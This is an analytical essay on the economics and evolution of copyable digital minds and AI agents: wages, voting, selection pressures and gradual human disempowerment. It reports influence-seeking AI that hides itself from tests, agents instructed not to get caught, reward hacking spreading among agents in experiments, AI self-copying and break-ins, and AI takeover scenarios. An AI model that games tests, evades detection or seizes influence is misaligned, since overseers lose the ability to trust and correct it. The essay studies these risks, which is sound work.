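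Epoch AI's analysis puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. These figures are its author's guesses, not results of the model. The analysis also addresses a common objection based on comparative advantage, the principle that people can gain from trade by specialising even if others do everything better. The principle implies that there could still be work for humans, but it doesn't guarantee that the work would pay any minimum amount.

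How well machines can replace people matters just as much. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) model "artificial labour", which does the work of people but which investors can accumulate like capital. More artificial labour lowers total labour income if it is a close enough substitute for human labour, and raises that income if it is a weak substitute. Near full automation, total labour income can shrink because fewer jobs remain for people, even while average pay in those jobs rises.

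Edhan and Hellman also examine how automation is funded. At first, some of the money comes from workers' savings, so automation that cuts wages too quickly could reduce its own funding. "Breakaway" is their term for the point at which income from capital and artificial labour can finance further automation. After that point, a fall in workers' savings no longer slows automation.

In Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *AGI Scenarios*, wages stay high until automation passes a threshold, then drop sharply even though some tasks still need people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) reaches a milder conclusion by changing one of Restrepo's assumptions. Moving around and handling objects may take far more computing power than mathematics. If so, people could keep essential physical jobs for a long time, or permanently if compute stops growing, and labour would keep a share of income.

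*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would raise average wages, even as labour's share fell. The result comes from a competitive economy with constant returns, in which the highest possible wage depends only on capital per worker. But if copies count as workers, mass copying could soon leave much less capital for each.

### When copies can vote

Copying could affect elections even faster than wages. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that digital beings with moral standing would seem to deserve political representation, but that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most power to whichever of them copied themselves fastest. If copies could vote in a country with a million human voters, someone could win a referendum by running slightly more than a million copies of a reliable supporter for one day. At $2 an hour per copy, this would cost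 about $48 million. The new majority could then strengthen its position by voting to remove any limits on copying. Shulman and Bostrom note that it could also control welfare payments and property rules.

Under one proposal, anyone who makes copies might have to share a single vote with them. A thousand copies of one voter would then have a thousandth of a vote each. To apply this rule, officials would have to know which minds are copies and decide how much editing turns a copy into someone new. Hanson agrees that one vote per em (a brain emulation) would work badly and considers weighting votes by speed. That would require intrusive monitoring. Because the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, this system would come close to allocating votes by computing power.

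Unlike most rules that keep wages up, a vote-sharing rule doesn't reduce how much anyone produces, so a country could keep it even if its neighbours did not.

### Whether one country could keep wages up

Suppose a government allows only 25 workers for each original one. Pay stops falling at $10 an hour, and whoever holds the permits can collect the $8 difference between pay and running costs. Output rises only fivefold, compared with 25-fold in a country without the limit. Firms could also buy the same work from abroad over a network for $2 an hour. To keep pay at $10, the country would have to shut out foreign digital labour and accept falling far behind the country without the limit.

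Hanson argued in 1994 that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay the change until some country went ahead. He also thought a delay would make the change more sudden and more unequal, since cheaper hardware would let the first uploads fill more jobs before others could compete. In *The Age of Em* he says strong global coordination could limit copying, but only with surveillance that would be hard to manage.

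Shulman and Bostrom also suggest requiring a licence to reproduce, or a bond large enough to support any new mind. If the bond were $100,000 and borrowing cost 5% a year, it would add about 57 cents an hour to the cost of a copy. Copying would stop after a 380-fold increase, when pay had fallen to $2.57 an hour. One country could probably afford this rule, but it would do little to keep wages up. A bond big enough to keep pay at $10 an hour would have the same problems as the limit on numbers.

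A minimum wage of $10 would do the same. It would also work only if the law treated digital minds as employees, because a firm that owns its workers as software doesn't pay them.

Taxes on land and natural resources look more promising. By the end of the $50 example, the owners of these resources receive $1,250 an hour for each original job. A 10% tax would raise $125, more than twice the $48 that each human worker has lost. Nobody can move land abroad, so one country could keep taxing it without driving production away. But a rival that spent the same money on weapons or more hardware could still gain an advantage.

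Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect that most income will eventually go to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots. They conclude that the policies most likely to reduce inequality for the long term are sharing out ownership of this capital or taxing its income to pay for a basic income. A single country would find such taxes harder to keep than a land tax, because investors can build the next data centre elsewhere. A country that uses foreign-owned computers and robots may also have trouble getting a share of the income these machines generate.

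Whatever the tax, the basic income would have to exclude most digital minds. If copies received equal shares of the $125, each of the 625 workers would get 20 cents an hour. Shulman and Bostrom warn that a fast-growing digital population could exhaust any such fund. But favouring humans would be hard to justify if the digital minds had equal moral status and greater need.

People could also live on what they own. Someone with an average share of the land in the example would go from $50 in wages and $50 in rent to $2 in wages and $1,250 in rent. Hanson therefore advised readers to invest in a wide range of assets and even to look for ways to sell part of their future wages. Living on assets wouldn't require every country to adopt the same policy, but the countries where the assets are would have to keep respecting human owners' rights.

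Most people would start with much less than an average share of capital. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything, Growiec and colleagues report 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for ownership of public stocks. In a passage of *Superintelligence* quoted in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom suggests that most humans in such an economy might be "idle rentiers", very poor and living on small savings or state subsidies. He and Hanson could each be right about people who start with different amounts of capital.

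The remaining hope is that productivity will grow faster than the number of workers. If an invention doubles what every worker produces, pay at the end of the $50 example rises from $2 to $4. Copying is then profitable again, so owners add copies until there are 2,500 workers for each original one and pay is back to $2. Growth can keep wages up only while something slows the copying, such as a shortage of chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that the "AI population" could grow 25-fold a year. To hold pay at $50 at that rate, productivity would have to rise fivefold every year. If capital kept pace with the workers and c in Epoch AI's model were only 0.1, a rise of 38% a year would be enough. A single country could not keep its wages higher this way for long, since the higher pay would attract more copies.

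### How far today's AI agents fit

Companies can already run as many copies of an AI agent as they have hardware for, and the cost of running each copy is falling quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that by March 2025, the price of running a model at least as good as GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in late 2022, had fallen 500-fold in less than three years.

Today's AI agents don't receive wages or decide whether to copy themselves. Their equivalent of a wage is the price that AI companies charge, and a handful of companies dominate the market. Growiec and colleagues think these companies are keeping prices low for now in order to grow. They also wrote in September 2026 that AI's economic effects had so far been disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. Labour's share of US income fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019, according to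 figures in *Resolving the automation paradox*, but copying can't explain that fall because companies couldn't yet put such agents to work.

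## Digital minds: which traits competition would keep

When pay falls to the cost of running a copy, a copy that earns slightly less than it costs soon loses its hardware to one that earns slightly more. The traits that produce this small difference in earnings then determine which digital minds exist. People already admire some of these traits, such as skill and concentration. Others, such as a readiness to be deleted, have no close equivalent in human working life.

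### Why selection would be fast

A child takes about 15 years to mature, but a copy of a digital mind is an adult as soon as it starts running. Bostrom thought a population of uploaded minds could double in days or less. If it doubled every three days, a single mind would have about a million copies in two months. A human family that doubled every 25 years would take 500 years to grow by the same factor.

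Copies also inherit what the original has learned. A copy of a surgeon can operate without the training that the surgeon's daughter would need. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary says that future AI systems could likewise pass on acquired traits, and could improve by design instead of relying on chance mutations.

Editing would speed this up further. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes a developer who trains thousands or millions of copies of one emulation in different ways, tests them, uses the best one as the template for the next generation and deletes the rest. The developer could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most of these alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, so the method depends on being able to delete the failures.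 If the method raised output by 1% a week, output would grow 68% in a year.

### The traits that would pay

Copies of a few willing people are enough to fill a job market. If engineers scan 1,000 people and only one agrees to unlimited copying, she and her copies make up 99.9% of the digital population after twenty doublings. Most people's views on being copied therefore have almost no effect on the views of most digital minds.

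A similar test applies to leisure. Suppose a copy costs $2 an hour to run, and enough copies work around the clock to hold pay at $2 an hour. A copy that spends a tenth of its time on music and friends costs $48 a day to run but earns $43.20. To break even, it has to be 11% more productive in its remaining hours. Rest might easily make it that much more productive. If the leisure only makes its life better, the copy would need savings or a generous owner to cover the loss. A mind that daydreams for six minutes in every hour loses the same share of its working time, so competition would favour focus as well as long hours.

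### Bostrom's two scenarios

In 2004, Bostrom followed this reasoning to two different scenarios. In the one he calls the Mindless Outsourcers, some people upload themselves and make many copies. Meanwhile, neuroscientists learn to isolate the parts of a mind that do particular jobs and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard work together better and earn more, so standards spread. Uploads begin to buy functions they used to perform themselves. They might rent an arithmetic module to do their accounts, a language module to put their thoughts into words, or an executive module to scan their goals and run their personal affairs. An upload that insists on doing its own thinking may enjoy it, but it pays more for the same result and gradually falls behind its competitors.

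Eventually there may be no whole minds left, only modules that trade with one another. Their economy could be richer and more intricate than anything today without containing anyone whose welfare matters. Bostrom objects to a world in which none of the machines is conscious, not to machines replacing biological humans.

This requires modules that can be separated and recombined. If a mathematics module works well only with the language module it developed alongside, minds of roughly human scope could remain the most efficient unit. Bostrom sees no strong reason to count on that, since the human design may be best only for brains made of neurons.

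The network of modules must also lack consciousness. Bostrom points out that most people don't think corporations and states are conscious, even though their members are. The comparison is imperfect, because employees communicate in words, while his modules would exchange signals much as the parts of a brain do.

Above all, competition would eliminate consciousness only if consciousness is useless for work, or if unconscious modules can do the same work more cheaply. Nobody knows whether either is true. If the processing that lets a mind plan and adapt also makes it conscious, firms that want minds that can plan will get conscious ones, whether or not they care about consciousness.

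The scenario Bostrom calls All-Work-And-No-Fun needs fewer assumptions. Minds stay whole and conscious, but humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship and parenting become rare or disappear because they no longer help minds compete. Humans enjoy these things because enjoying them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but it may not keep helping. The fittest way of life might be endless repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure. The scenario assumes that enjoyment neither makes workers more productive nor helps them get anything else they need to survive.

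Animals and people have always spent a lot on display, which is one reason to doubt that premise. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to carry it, and a digital mind that wrote poetry might similarly be showing that it had capacity to spare. Bostrom gives three replies. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which minds that reproduce by copying wouldn't need. Auditors might inspect a mind directly, just as lenders today look at bank statements rather than expensive watches. And display can be worthless, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth.

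A more serious gap is that workers might enjoy the work. A mind that loves checking figures could earn as much as one that gets no pleasure from it, and in that case competition would not remove the pleasure. A population of such minds would still lack most of what Bostrom values, but it would be much better than a miserable one.

Minds that keep their hobbies could survive in the same numbers while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards zero. They could, for instance, own land and pay for their leisure out of rent. Bostrom still calls this outcome a disaster, because everyone else would use up resources that could have supported better lives. He also doubts that the majority would respect the minority's property forever.

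### Groups of copies that share a goal

Shulman argues that the winners might be groups rather than individuals. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if each member would accept deletion to further aims they all share.

Much of the advantage comes from working only when fresh. Suppose an ordinary emulation works ten hours a day at an average of 70% of its best pace, producing seven hours' worth of peak output. A superorganism saves one member's state after a good rest. When a short task comes in, it starts a copy from that state, runs it for an hour and deletes it. The same hardware can then produce 24 hours' worth of peak output a day, about 3.4 times as much, with the group deleting 24 copies. If groups like this set the rate of pay, the ordinary emulation would earn only 29% of its running costs. For longer jobs, the group can save a new state once a copy has learned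 the background.

Trust would also be easier to establish. Managers could test one saved state exhaustively, with staged temptations and direct inspection of its software. Every copy would start with the loyalties they had checked, and they would delete it before experience could change those loyalties. A superorganism could also develop a valuable skill and keep its price high, since no member would secretly sell extra copies. Self-interested emulations would need patents and police to prevent such sales.

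Shulman extends the argument to war. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy an enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Those losses would be a catastrophe for a society of individuals who want to live, but a superorganism could treat them as ordinary turnover and use hardware captured from the enemy to replace its dead.

This could begin even if few people had suitable attitudes. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought she dies. Someone who thinks she dies might still accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death.

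But identical copies don't automatically share a goal. Two copies of a selfish person would each want to be the one that survives. Shulman's argument depends on finding people who identify with all their copies, or who care about something more than their own survival, and on training that strengthens these attitudes. Copies would also share blind spots, so a lie that fooled one might fool the others too.

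Shulman thinks superorganisms would make a singleton easier to create. Copies with fixed loyalties could staff a permanent tyranny, or rival groups could use joint teams of such copies to monitor a treaty.

### Systems that seek influence

AI systems trained from scratch would not start with a human's loyalties or any particular goals. In the second part of *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers which goals training might give them. Training searches through many possible programs and keeps those that score well. Some of these programs may seek influence, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Scoring well would help them gain it, because developers deploy the programs that score well. Tests for influence-seeking would then remove the programs that hide it poorly and leave those that are best at appearing harmless.

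Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He worried that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while only a few would lead it to do just what its developers wanted. If influence-seekers became common, people might keep fixing small failures until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack caused many automated systems to fail together. People might then be unable to regain control.

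Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects a similar result from competition between the companies and armies that use AI. He starts from the claim that AI meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: AI systems differ, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers copy the ones that work. Several generations could pass in minutes, so a human lifetime might contain millions or billions.

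Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught. The agents may behave identically for months. But whenever breaking the law is profitable and unlikely to be detected, only the second agent can do so, so its owner grows faster and other companies copy the instruction. Hendrycks thinks competition would spread deception and power-seeking in the same way. He calls such agents selfish, meaning that they spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. This definition is so broad that an AI system that takes over someone's job can count as selfish even if it is entirely obedient.

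### Breeding or evolution

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's three conditions. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders decide which dogs reproduce. Many breeds are gentle and obedient because breeders don't let aggressive dogs reproduce. Blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, but people have so far chosen which AI systems to build, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication. In their view, Hendrycks shows that AI evolves in Lewontin's minimal sense, but then draws conclusions that hold only for evolution in the wild.

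They don't think domesticated AI is necessarily safe. An army could breed AI weapons for lethality, as people have bred fighting dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money. They deny, however, that a ruthless market is enough to produce this. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators punish them.

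The airline example works because the person who buys the ticket is also on the plane, and everyone hears about a crash. But when an agent breaks the law undetected, its owner gets the profit and someone else suffers the harm. Breeders can also select against only the traits they can see. So Boudry and Friederich have a good answer to the claim that markets will breed AI systems that harm their customers in obvious ways, but their answer is weaker when the harm is hidden or falls on others.

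In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper that separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. They thought AI research was moving towards ecosystem scenarios. They also pointed out that farmers breed animals for milk or fur, while developers breed AI for intelligence, the trait that lets humans keep control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answered that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. That is weak evidence about AI agents, since a chess program can only choose moves.

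Both sides agree that feral AI would be hard to eradicate, because imperfect attempts would leave the most elusive strains, as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite recent experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into vulnerable computers to make copies. They accept that this is not yet evolution, but say it makes the ecosystem scenario possible. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction until someone defines measurable signs that a group of AI agents has begun to evolve.

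### Experiments on populations of AI agents

Researchers have begun to watch traits spread through groups of AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The experiments used 20,111 agents based on six leading commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

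Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that kept a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Results depended heavily on the model, however, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

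This shows that imitation can make a rare habit common within a few rounds, even among agents that run on the same model. It doesn't show selection over generations, because agents that cheated weren't copied more often, honest agents weren't replaced, and the models never changed.

The cheating habit also passed poorly from one agent to the next. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When fresh agents took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Cheating could build up over generations only if something carried it forward, such as a shared memory or the next model's training data. Vaid leaves open whether that would happen.

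Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested selection over generations. In each run, 20 agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it. The model wrote the new agent's prompt by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

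In one market, wrong answers cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token, or fragment of text, that they wrote. The average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Agents got no reward for mistakes, but working through a sum takes tokens. An agent that wrote 309 a round would go bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that wrote 160 would last until the seventeenth. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random in a third set of runs, accuracy didn't fall, so rewriting prompts can't by itself explain the drop.

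The agents knew nothing about the payment rules and received no feedback, so none of them could have planned this. In Bostrom's scenarios, too, something valuable disappears because it costs money and nobody pays for it. Boudry and Friederich could fairly answer that Pilgrim and colleagues chose a foolish rule and that real customers would stop paying for wrong sums, but that answer applies only to qualities that customers check.

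Even when each person chooses an agent sensibly, the collective result can be bad. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who chose an AI model, told it to act either for the group or for themselves, and tended to copy users who earned more. In one of the games, each player either keeps one unit or puts it into a pot, which is doubled and shared equally. Each player ends up with two units if everyone contributes and one if nobody does. But a contributor gets back half of her own unit in a group of 4 and only about 3% of it in a group of 64. In larger groups, selfish instructions came to dominate and total earnings were low.

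Repeated games between two players can turn out differently, since each can punish the other. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 simulation of such games, found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. All these experiments start with models trained on human writing. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) attributes both the aggression and the cooperation of its simulated agents to that training. Thousands of generations of selection might produce minds with quite different habits.

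### Would working emulations live well?

Emulations would begin with the tastes of the people they were scanned from. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that most of them would find life worth living. Employers would copy able people who like to work, and happy workers tend to be productive. Comfortable virtual surroundings would cost little compared with running the mind that enjoys them. Like emulations, most humans in history lived near subsistence, and Hanson doesn't think their lives were worthless. He expects many copies to exist for only a few hours, do one task and then end or retire to a much slower speed. An emulation used to this might see ending as similar to forgetting an afternoon.

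Caplan raised two objections to this in his review of the book. He asked why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with hardly any life outside work, and why owners wouldn't use the threat of pain or death to make emulations work harder. Hanson's point about happy workers partly answers the second objection, since frightened workers may be bad at jobs that need judgement or initiative. But that depends on the job. If fear raised output in even a few large occupations, competition would favour owners who used it, and an emulation that couldn't leave its owner's hardware couldn't resign.

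Alexander's 2016 review raised a different worry, that the economy might stop serving anyone. He imagined a battery company that replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a design algorithm and its CEO with business software. Then banks replace the human shareholders, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other companies instead of into family cars. Each step is profitable, but eventually nobody benefits from the batteries. In *Meditations on Moloch* he had already suggested that consciousness might be the last thing competitors gave up.

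Much of the disagreement is about how far engineers can edit a mind. Hanson assumes that engineers can copy emulations and make small adjustments to them but don't understand them well enough to redesign them, so the workers stay recognisably human. Bostrom's outsourcers can take minds apart. Hanson's picture could therefore be right at first and Bostrom's later. Hanson thinks the age of emulations might last only a year or two before something else replaces it, although the fastest emulations would experience that time as thousands of years.

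## What happens to people when states and firms no longer need them

Digital minds that can do any job would weaken one of the main reasons for governments to keep their people healthy, educated and reasonably content. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at the AI company Anthropic, made this argument in an interview with Rob Wiblin in August 2025. He thinks Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because the states needed them.

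### Why states came to look after people

Suppose a government collects 30% of what its people produce. Schooling costs $1,000 a year per worker and raises each worker's output by $5,000. The treasury gets back $1,500, so even a ruler who doesn't care about the people will pay for schools. If machines then do most of the work and schooling adds only $500 to a person's output, the treasury gets back $150 and loses $850. A ruler who depends on a mass army must also keep the soldiers willing to fight, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd of their own neighbours. If machines did the fighting, the ruler would no longer face these limits.

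Duvenaud also thinks democracy spread through competition rather than moral progress. In his view, countries that schooled their people and gave them a share in government became richer and stronger in war. The military half of this claim is doubtful. Michael Beckley's *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* concludes that Western democracies dominate conventional warfare mainly because they are more economically developed, not because of their political institutions. Democracy may still have helped by making countries richer. But Duvenaud's forecast doesn't depend on whether democracy made armies stronger, because citizens would still lose importance if wealth wins wars and machines produce the wealth.

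Rulers can't have served their subjects only because they needed them. Heldring (2025), in *Historical Government*, finds that early governments were diverse and that some fostered order and prosperity. Later governments went through innovation and frequent collapse rather than evolving steadily towards the modern form. Competition may have caused some of the collapses, but this history gives little reason to expect every state to settle quickly on whatever arrangement suits the latest technology.

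### What competition does to the inside of a state

*Anarchy as Architect*, by Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), makes the general case that competition under anarchy, together with the technology of the time, shapes how states are organised internally. "Anarchy" is the international relations term for a world with no authority above its states. The reasoning is much the same as in Dafoe's military–economic adaptationism. Competition favours states that look after educated, willing workers when technology makes those workers a source of strength, but it can work against the workers when technology makes them a cost.

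MacInnes presented related work with Dafoe at a workshop in July 2025. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, MacInnes argued that technological competition can sometimes push states to reduce protections for their own citizens, and drew historical parallels. Liam Patell of the Center for the Governance of AI then replied directly, using evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when the successful ones multiply. He argued that some equilibria preserve citizens' welfare under certain conditions, for example when only two states compete.

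The two-state table from the start of this subject can illustrate why the number of states might matter, although it isn't Patell's model. Suppose the safeguard is welfare spending that no longer pays for itself. If both states keep it, each grows 3% a year. If one state drops it, that state grows 4% for one year. Its rival then drops it too, and both grow 2% a year from then on. Compared with keeping the spending, the first state gains one percentage point of growth in the first year and loses one in every later year. Its government will keep the spending if it gives each year's growth at least half as much weight as the previous year's.

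The more states there are, the more likely it is that at least one will cut welfare whatever the others do. If each state has a 5% chance of having a government that does this, the chance of at least one such government is about 10% with two states and 64% with twenty. The other states then have to choose between copying it and falling behind.

Even with two states, the result depends on what governments want. The state that cuts welfare first grows about 3% larger relative to its rival in the year before the rival responds, and it keeps that lead afterward. Cutting first is therefore a mistake for a government that cares about its own country's growth, but it works for one that wants to outrank its rival. If a 3% lead were enough to win a war, retaliation would come too late. So the pessimistic case is strongest when many states compete, cuts are hard to detect and a brief lead is decisive.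 It also requires that welfare weaken states on balance.

Milner and Solstad found that states adopt technology more slowly when power is concentrated. This gives Patell's example some indirect support, since power is more concentrated between two dominant states than among ten equal ones. But their theory also implies that near equals have the most to fear from each other. The Cold War can't resolve this, because both superpowers needed workers and soldiers throughout. Comparing how states treated people who could neither work nor fight as rivalry with other states rose and fell would be more informative.

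### How the economy, the state and culture could come loose

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Duvenaud and others, extends the argument beyond states. It starts from the idea that people influence large social systems both through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy, and because those systems depend on them. AI that replaces human work and thought could weaken both kinds of influence, even if no AI system seizes power.

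In the economy, people influence production as workers, managers and customers. If their wages fall, companies have less reason to make what they want and more reason to supply whoever still has money, including other companies. One might expect firms to hold back because their workers are also their customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows why competing firms may not. In its model, each firm automates this share of its tasks:

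(s − ℓ/N) / k

Here s is the saving from automating a task, ℓ is the spending that firms as a group lose as a result, N is the number of firms, and k measures how quickly further automation becomes more costly. If the firms cooperated, the share would be (s − ℓ)/k, because they would count the whole loss rather than one firm's part of it. If either formula is negative, firms automate nothing.

Suppose s is $10, ℓ is $16 and k is $20. Cooperating firms would automate nothing, because each automated task would lose them $6 more in sales than it saved. Two competing firms would each automate 10% of their tasks, and eight would each automate 40%. Rivals' decisions affect a firm's profits but not its gain from automating one more task, so it has no reason to wait for them. Cooperating firms would start automating only if the saving exceeded $16, and a planner who also counted workers' losses would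 require a larger saving.

This trap harms firms only if nobody replaces the lost spending. If the owners of machines spend what workers no longer can, ℓ falls to zero, and firms automate 50% whether they compete or cooperate. Workers are then pushed out of the economy at no loss to their employers.

The state could similarly stop depending on its citizens. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to give its citizens a say than one that taxes their work. It may also come to rely on AI for administration, policing and defence. Strikes and tax revolts would lose their force, and AI would have replaced the officials who might have refused an order.

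Culture has so far needed people to spread it, so a custom that ruins everyone who adopts it tends to die out with them. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read most of what circulates, ideas could spread among machines whether or not they benefit people. Evidence on this is still thin. At the July workshop, Tianyi Alex Qiu of Peking University presented empirical work on a feedback loop in which AI output influences what people produce. The loop could entrench particular values or practices.

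Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues worry most about how these losses could reinforce each other. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and favourable laws and opinions help them earn more. A government that depends on those companies' taxes will hesitate to restrain them. Voters who get their news and much of their companionship from AI systems may come to see the arrangement as normal. In the past, people could often use one system to correct another, as when voters made governments regulate factories. That remedy fails if the economy, the state and culture all drift away from human interests at once.

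*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms behind this scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It notes that such accounts assume AI will progress without interruption while people gradually lose power. But mass unemployment might cause unrest, reduce demand sharply or lead a government to shut data centres, and any of these could slow the process that caused the unemployment. Defenders of the scenario have to explain why the effects that reinforce this process would be stronger than the ones that interrupt it.

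### Duvenaud's growth-seeking beings

In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud expects the early years to be good for the average person. Goods and services become cheap, and people may live in luxury for a long time while the machine economy keeps doubling. The danger comes once something basic, perhaps land or power, becomes scarce. By then, a family living on an acre could be using resources that would support millions of digital minds, and the government or the digital minds might see the family as criminally decadent.

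Duvenaud thinks that, by default, selection favours "locust-like beings" that want growth for its own sake. In a keynote at the July workshop, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had asked whether anyone can compete with "Locusts" that use all their resources to replicate as fast as possible, according to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*.

AI systems that obey their owners would not solve this problem, because the owners are also competing. If a chief executive asks an obedient system how to keep up with a rival, it may correctly advise replacing the staff. A minister's system may correctly advise spending less on people and more on computing. Each system does what its owner wants, but together they produce a result no owner wanted. An owner can tell a system to put people first, but must then accept any competitive disadvantage that results.

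Duvenaud puts the chance of doom by 2100 at 70–80%. By doom he means a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, and he more or less includes one where humans die out and interesting successors replace them. If he considered a flourishing population of such successors a good outcome, his estimate would fall to 5–10%. Most of the figure therefore depends on what he values, and someone could accept his forecast of events but reject his conclusion. The figure also includes sudden change. He thinks the most likely course is that people lose some of their power gradually, then lose the rest when AI systems stop obeying or take over quickly.

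### Whether people could live on capital and votes

Wiblin objected that if humans own all the AI systems, the profits go to humans, who should be richer and more powerful than ever. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett is optimistic even about AI systems that don't share human goals. He expects them to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people within existing institutions, because trade can benefit both sides.

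Duvenaud answers that owning everything at the start may not be enough. English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution had land and political connections, and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet they largely missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. He admits he has no decisive argument that people wouldn't keep some small rent forever.

Suppose people own half of all capital and spend part of the return, so their wealth grows 8% a year. AI-run firms with no human shareholders own the rest, reinvest everything and grow 10% a year. After a century of continuous growth, people are nearly 3,000 times richer but own only 12% of all capital. If land prices have risen as fast as the whole economy, people can afford only about a quarter as much land as before. They could live very well on machine-made goods, and those who already owned land could stay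 on it as long as the law protected them. But their security would depend on the legal system, and their share of the power to defend it would be shrinking.

To test the capital argument, it would help to know how much of the AI industry ordinary households own, directly or through pension funds, and whether owners who contribute nothing else keep their claims when a government badly wants the money.

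Votes might protect people who own little. Governments already support many retired people who will never work again, so states don't always abandon people whose work they don't need. But retired people can vote, and the workers who pay for them expect to grow old too. Oil states are another partial comparison, since much of their revenue doesn't depend on their citizens' work. Norway combines oil wealth with democracy, Qatar gives its citizens generous benefits but little political power, and Equatorial Guinea has left most of its people poor. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that institutions built while a state needed its people can last after it stops needing them, but doesn't show that they would last if every rival state stopped needing people too.

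Duvenaud expects elections to continue but to matter less. Politicians would increasingly pass on what AI advisers told them. Candidates would promise to protect jobs, then find that international competition left them no workable way to do so. If 30% or 40% of people had no work and plenty of time to protest, he thinks governments would restrict civil liberties to avoid collapse. People would also compete over a basic income. If its total were fixed, one group's gain would be another's loss, so each group would have a reason to want the others silenced.

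Wiblin saw a tension in this, since people would lose power while having more time, and more AI help, to make trouble. Duvenaud replied that their capacity for trouble would provoke a crackdown, and that governments would no longer need to let people move freely to get to work. This is plausible for a weak government facing constant blockades, but a rich one might find it easier to buy people off.

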